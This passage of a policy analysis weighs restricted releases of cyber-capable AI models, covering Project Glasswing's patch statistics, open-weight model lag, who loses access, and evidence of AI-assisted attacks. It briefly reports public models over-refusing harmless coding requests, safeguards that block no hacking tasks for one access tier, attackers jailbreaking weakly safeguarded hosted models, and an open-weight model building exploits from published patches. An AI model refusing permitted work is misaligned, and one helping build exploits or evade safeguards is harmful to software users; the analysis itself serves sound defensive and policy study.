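Even then, a short delay may not help much. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A customer that found a similar flaw on the first day of OpenAI's preview would probably still have been fixing it when the public got the model. A delay of that length is more useful for testing safeguards.

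Partner-only access gives defenders the model. According to the programme's main page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners were 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The restriction depends on each partner's security, since a stolen login at any of them could give an attacker the model.

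In October, Anthropic expanded its programme for verified users to three tiers, which security teams can apply to join. Defense Access covers work such as analysing flaws and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing's existing partners moved there. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from the hacking test CyScenarioBench. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users and 46 for Defense Access. They blocked none for Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same as with no safeguards. For users with Red Team Access, Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on vetting them properly and noticing if they misuse the model.

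Anthropic also offers a model's results without access to the model. In August it began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. But attackers can use a list of flaws too. Although the product is meant for code the customer owns, anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account, so Anthropic still has to watch what customers scan.

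### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Glasswing is the easiest of these programmes to assess because Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue has had less time to produce results because it was due to give defenders Astra's advanced functions only after the September launch.

In Glasswing's first month, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. By July, the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities. Anthropic based that figure on a survey that only some partners answered, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high if the partners who answered were those who had used the model most.

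It is much less clear how many of these flaws the partners fixed. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. A few partners have given details. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

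The open-source figures are public and cover flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
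| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The delay comes from people having to check and fix what the model finds. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate vulnerabilities, though they judged 94% of those to be real. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has sent more than 60% of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, which gets the reports out faster but leaves maintainers to find the mistakes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing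 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a discouraging example from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had not yet judged the other nine.

Maintainers also rated many of the real flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their severity ratings for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

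Garrity, who works at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the project has achieved even less than the table suggests, because Anthropic's detailed ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, while its summary lists 629. Garrity had complained of a similar mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. KIberblick found that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right but also draws conclusions that Anthropic's numbers don't support. By either count, maintainers have fixed only a small fraction of the flaws reported to them.

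Anthropic warned in May that Mythos Preview was adding work to an overloaded system. In October, when it launched a wider programme to help defenders, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

Companies can fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This makes the partners' unseen results look more promising, since they too were mostly working on their own software. But Opus 4.7 was generally available, so defenders could make a lot of progress without the restricted model.

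### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction protects people only until attackers can get an equally capable model without effective safeguards. In practice, this usually means an open-weight model. If the developer would otherwise have released its model to everyone at once, then

**time gained = length of the restriction or lag to the next unrestricted model, whichever is shorter**

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry measured the lag between open-weight and closed models with an index of hacking tests. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

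A newer comparison produced a similar result. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, tested both models on three new simulated networks. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. Mythos Preview, released in April, did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, so Mythos Preview's lead in attacking networks lasted at most seven months.

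The restricted model's lead in writing exploits may have lasted longer. In July, the earlier Kimi K3 could get through a weakly defended network but could not complete a single browser exploit. But the lead could have been shorter in practice if attackers jailbroke a rival's capable but weakly safeguarded hosted model.

Open-weight models trail closed models by less time in general ability than in cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. The tests for general and cyber ability differ, so this doesn't show that the cyber lag is about to halve, but a developer planning around a six-month lag should allow for a shorter one.

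The value of the time depends on what defenders do with it:

**serious flaws patched = months gained × patches per month × share that are serious**

Between 22 May and 2 November, open-source maintainers patched 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported, or about 99 a month. If the maintainers' severity ratings apply to all of them, about 51% were serious.

| Time gained | Patches | Serious flaws patched |
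|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 42 | 22 |
| 4 months | 390 | 200 |
| 6.5 months | 640 | 330 |
| 12 months | 1,180 | 610 |

At this rate, even a year's lag would leave most of the reported flaws unpatched. Doubling the number of patches a month would achieve as much as doubling the lag and is probably easier, because the lag depends on developers in other countries. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which gives out credits for using Claude. Claude can help write patches, but a person still has to review each one, and the maintainers had said they were short of time.

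The table covers only open-source software, not what the partners fixed in their own products. If they patched just a tenth of the 129,000 flaws they had found by July, they fixed nearly 13,000, or 20 times the open-source total. The case for Glasswing therefore depends mostly on results that outsiders can't check.

The table also counts every patch as a gain from the restriction. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, many more defenders would have searched their code with it, and some would have patched the same flaws. The real gain is the number of flaws that defenders fixed before attackers could find them, minus the number they would have fixed in time under an open release. Nobody has measured that difference. It is probably largest for software such as operating systems and browsers, where a few organisations control the code and a single flaw exposes millions of people.

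A patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing one can help attackers. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The time spent distributing a patch must therefore be subtracted from the time gained. If the lag is six and a half months and users take one month to install an update, defenders have five and a half months to find and fix flaws. Once open-weight models can build exploits from patches, releasing many new patches also gives attackers more hints about where the flaws are.

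### Who bears the cost

A restricted release mostly harms defenders outside the chosen group. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Glasswing then had about 200 partners, at most one in a thousand of those. Many more people rely on the partners' software, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a patch to Windows does little to protect a hospital from flaws in software it wrote itself or in a badly configured network.

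Small firms are at a particular disadvantage. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described the original programme as differential access for a few major technology companies. They already had the largest security teams. Choosing them made sense if the aim was to protect the most users quickly, but it gave them a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. The June expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, and the tiers introduced in October let others apply. Applicants still have to prove who they are and what they do, which is harder for a volunteer or a freelance researcher than for a bank.

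Foreign allies had less reliable access than US organisations. The June partners came from more than 15 countries, and Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also joined. Within days, the US export controls cut off foreign users, and selected US organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. Favouring US organisations in this way is a poor way to protect even Americans, because US companies depend on software written abroad.

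Restriction also makes research harder. Public Claude models block most cyber work, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company is still trying to make them refuse fewer harmless coding requests. Outsiders can't easily check claims about a model they can't use. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but this left the public to judge the restriction largely on the company's word.

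Some of these users will turn to open-weight models. A researcher whose request Fable 5 refuses can try it on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models are much cheaper to run. The slightly older tool may be good enough for defenders, but attackers who switch escape the monitoring that might have exposed them. The longer a developer blocks abilities that people can already download, the more users it loses and the less misuse it can monitor, with little protection in return.

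### Whether delay is worthwhile if the models will arrive anyway

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should have Mythos. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people.

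Uren was right about the direction but too early. AISI's results suggest that no open-weight model matched Mythos 5 on networks until November, and maintainers patched several hundred open-source flaws in the meantime. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It presented Glasswing as a way to prepare for that, and never claimed that it could keep such abilities from attackers permanently.

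A delay of months can prevent some harm permanently. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in June and users install the patch in July, an attacker who gets a capable model in November can't use that flaw against them. If nobody fixes the flaw, the restriction only moves the attack from June to November, which is still worth something to the victim, but much less. The argument that the models will arrive anyway is therefore strong against a restriction alone, and weaker against one paired with a large patching effort.

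It is also stronger for software that nobody updates. A factory controller that its owner replaces every 20 years will be as vulnerable after a six-month delay as before it, unless the owner uses the time to disconnect it from the internet or add other protection.

The reply has its own weakness, because programmers write new flaws every day and a stronger model finds old ones that Mythos Preview missed. Each new level of ability may therefore call for another restriction and another round of patching. Defenders would gain a lasting advantage only if they used the models to check new code before releasing it, as some Glasswing partners have begun to do.

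### Attacks with comparable models

If restriction was preventing much harm, attacks should increase once people can get comparable models freely. So far the evidence for this is weak.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", the name people gave to a run of critical flaws disclosed that month in products such as GitLab, which many programmers use to store and share code. Lambert sees this as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But a disclosure means that someone has reported a flaw, so we would also expect more disclosures if defenders were using AI well. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency security teams as partly a sign that the system was working. A huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed at the end of the month, but Lambert warns against reading much into it because that industry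 has been hacked for years.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, lists cases in which AI carried out much of an intrusion. One is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, months before Mythos Preview, so attackers could already do damage with weaker models. Another is the break-in at Hugging Face, which was an accident during OpenAI's testing. The case closest to a relevant attack comes from a report that suspected Chinese hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The account is second-hand, and the attacks came before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the release can't have caused them.

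By November, VulnCheck had traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It is fair evidence that most of these flaws were not very attractive to attackers, but weak evidence of what attackers could do with a model like Mythos. Maintainers had received warnings about the flaws on the list, and the list can't include a flaw that an attacker found with an open-weight model and kept secret.

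Attacks have also had very little time to appear. An open-weight model at about Mythos 5's level had been available for only a few weeks when AISI published its comparison. Investigators may take months to discover an intrusion, and may never learn which model the attacker used. Lee's Firefox exploits are much stronger evidence, but only of what attackers could do. A better sign of harm would be a sustained rise in the number of zero-days that investigators find already in use, especially if they also recover logs showing that an AI model found the vulnerabilities.
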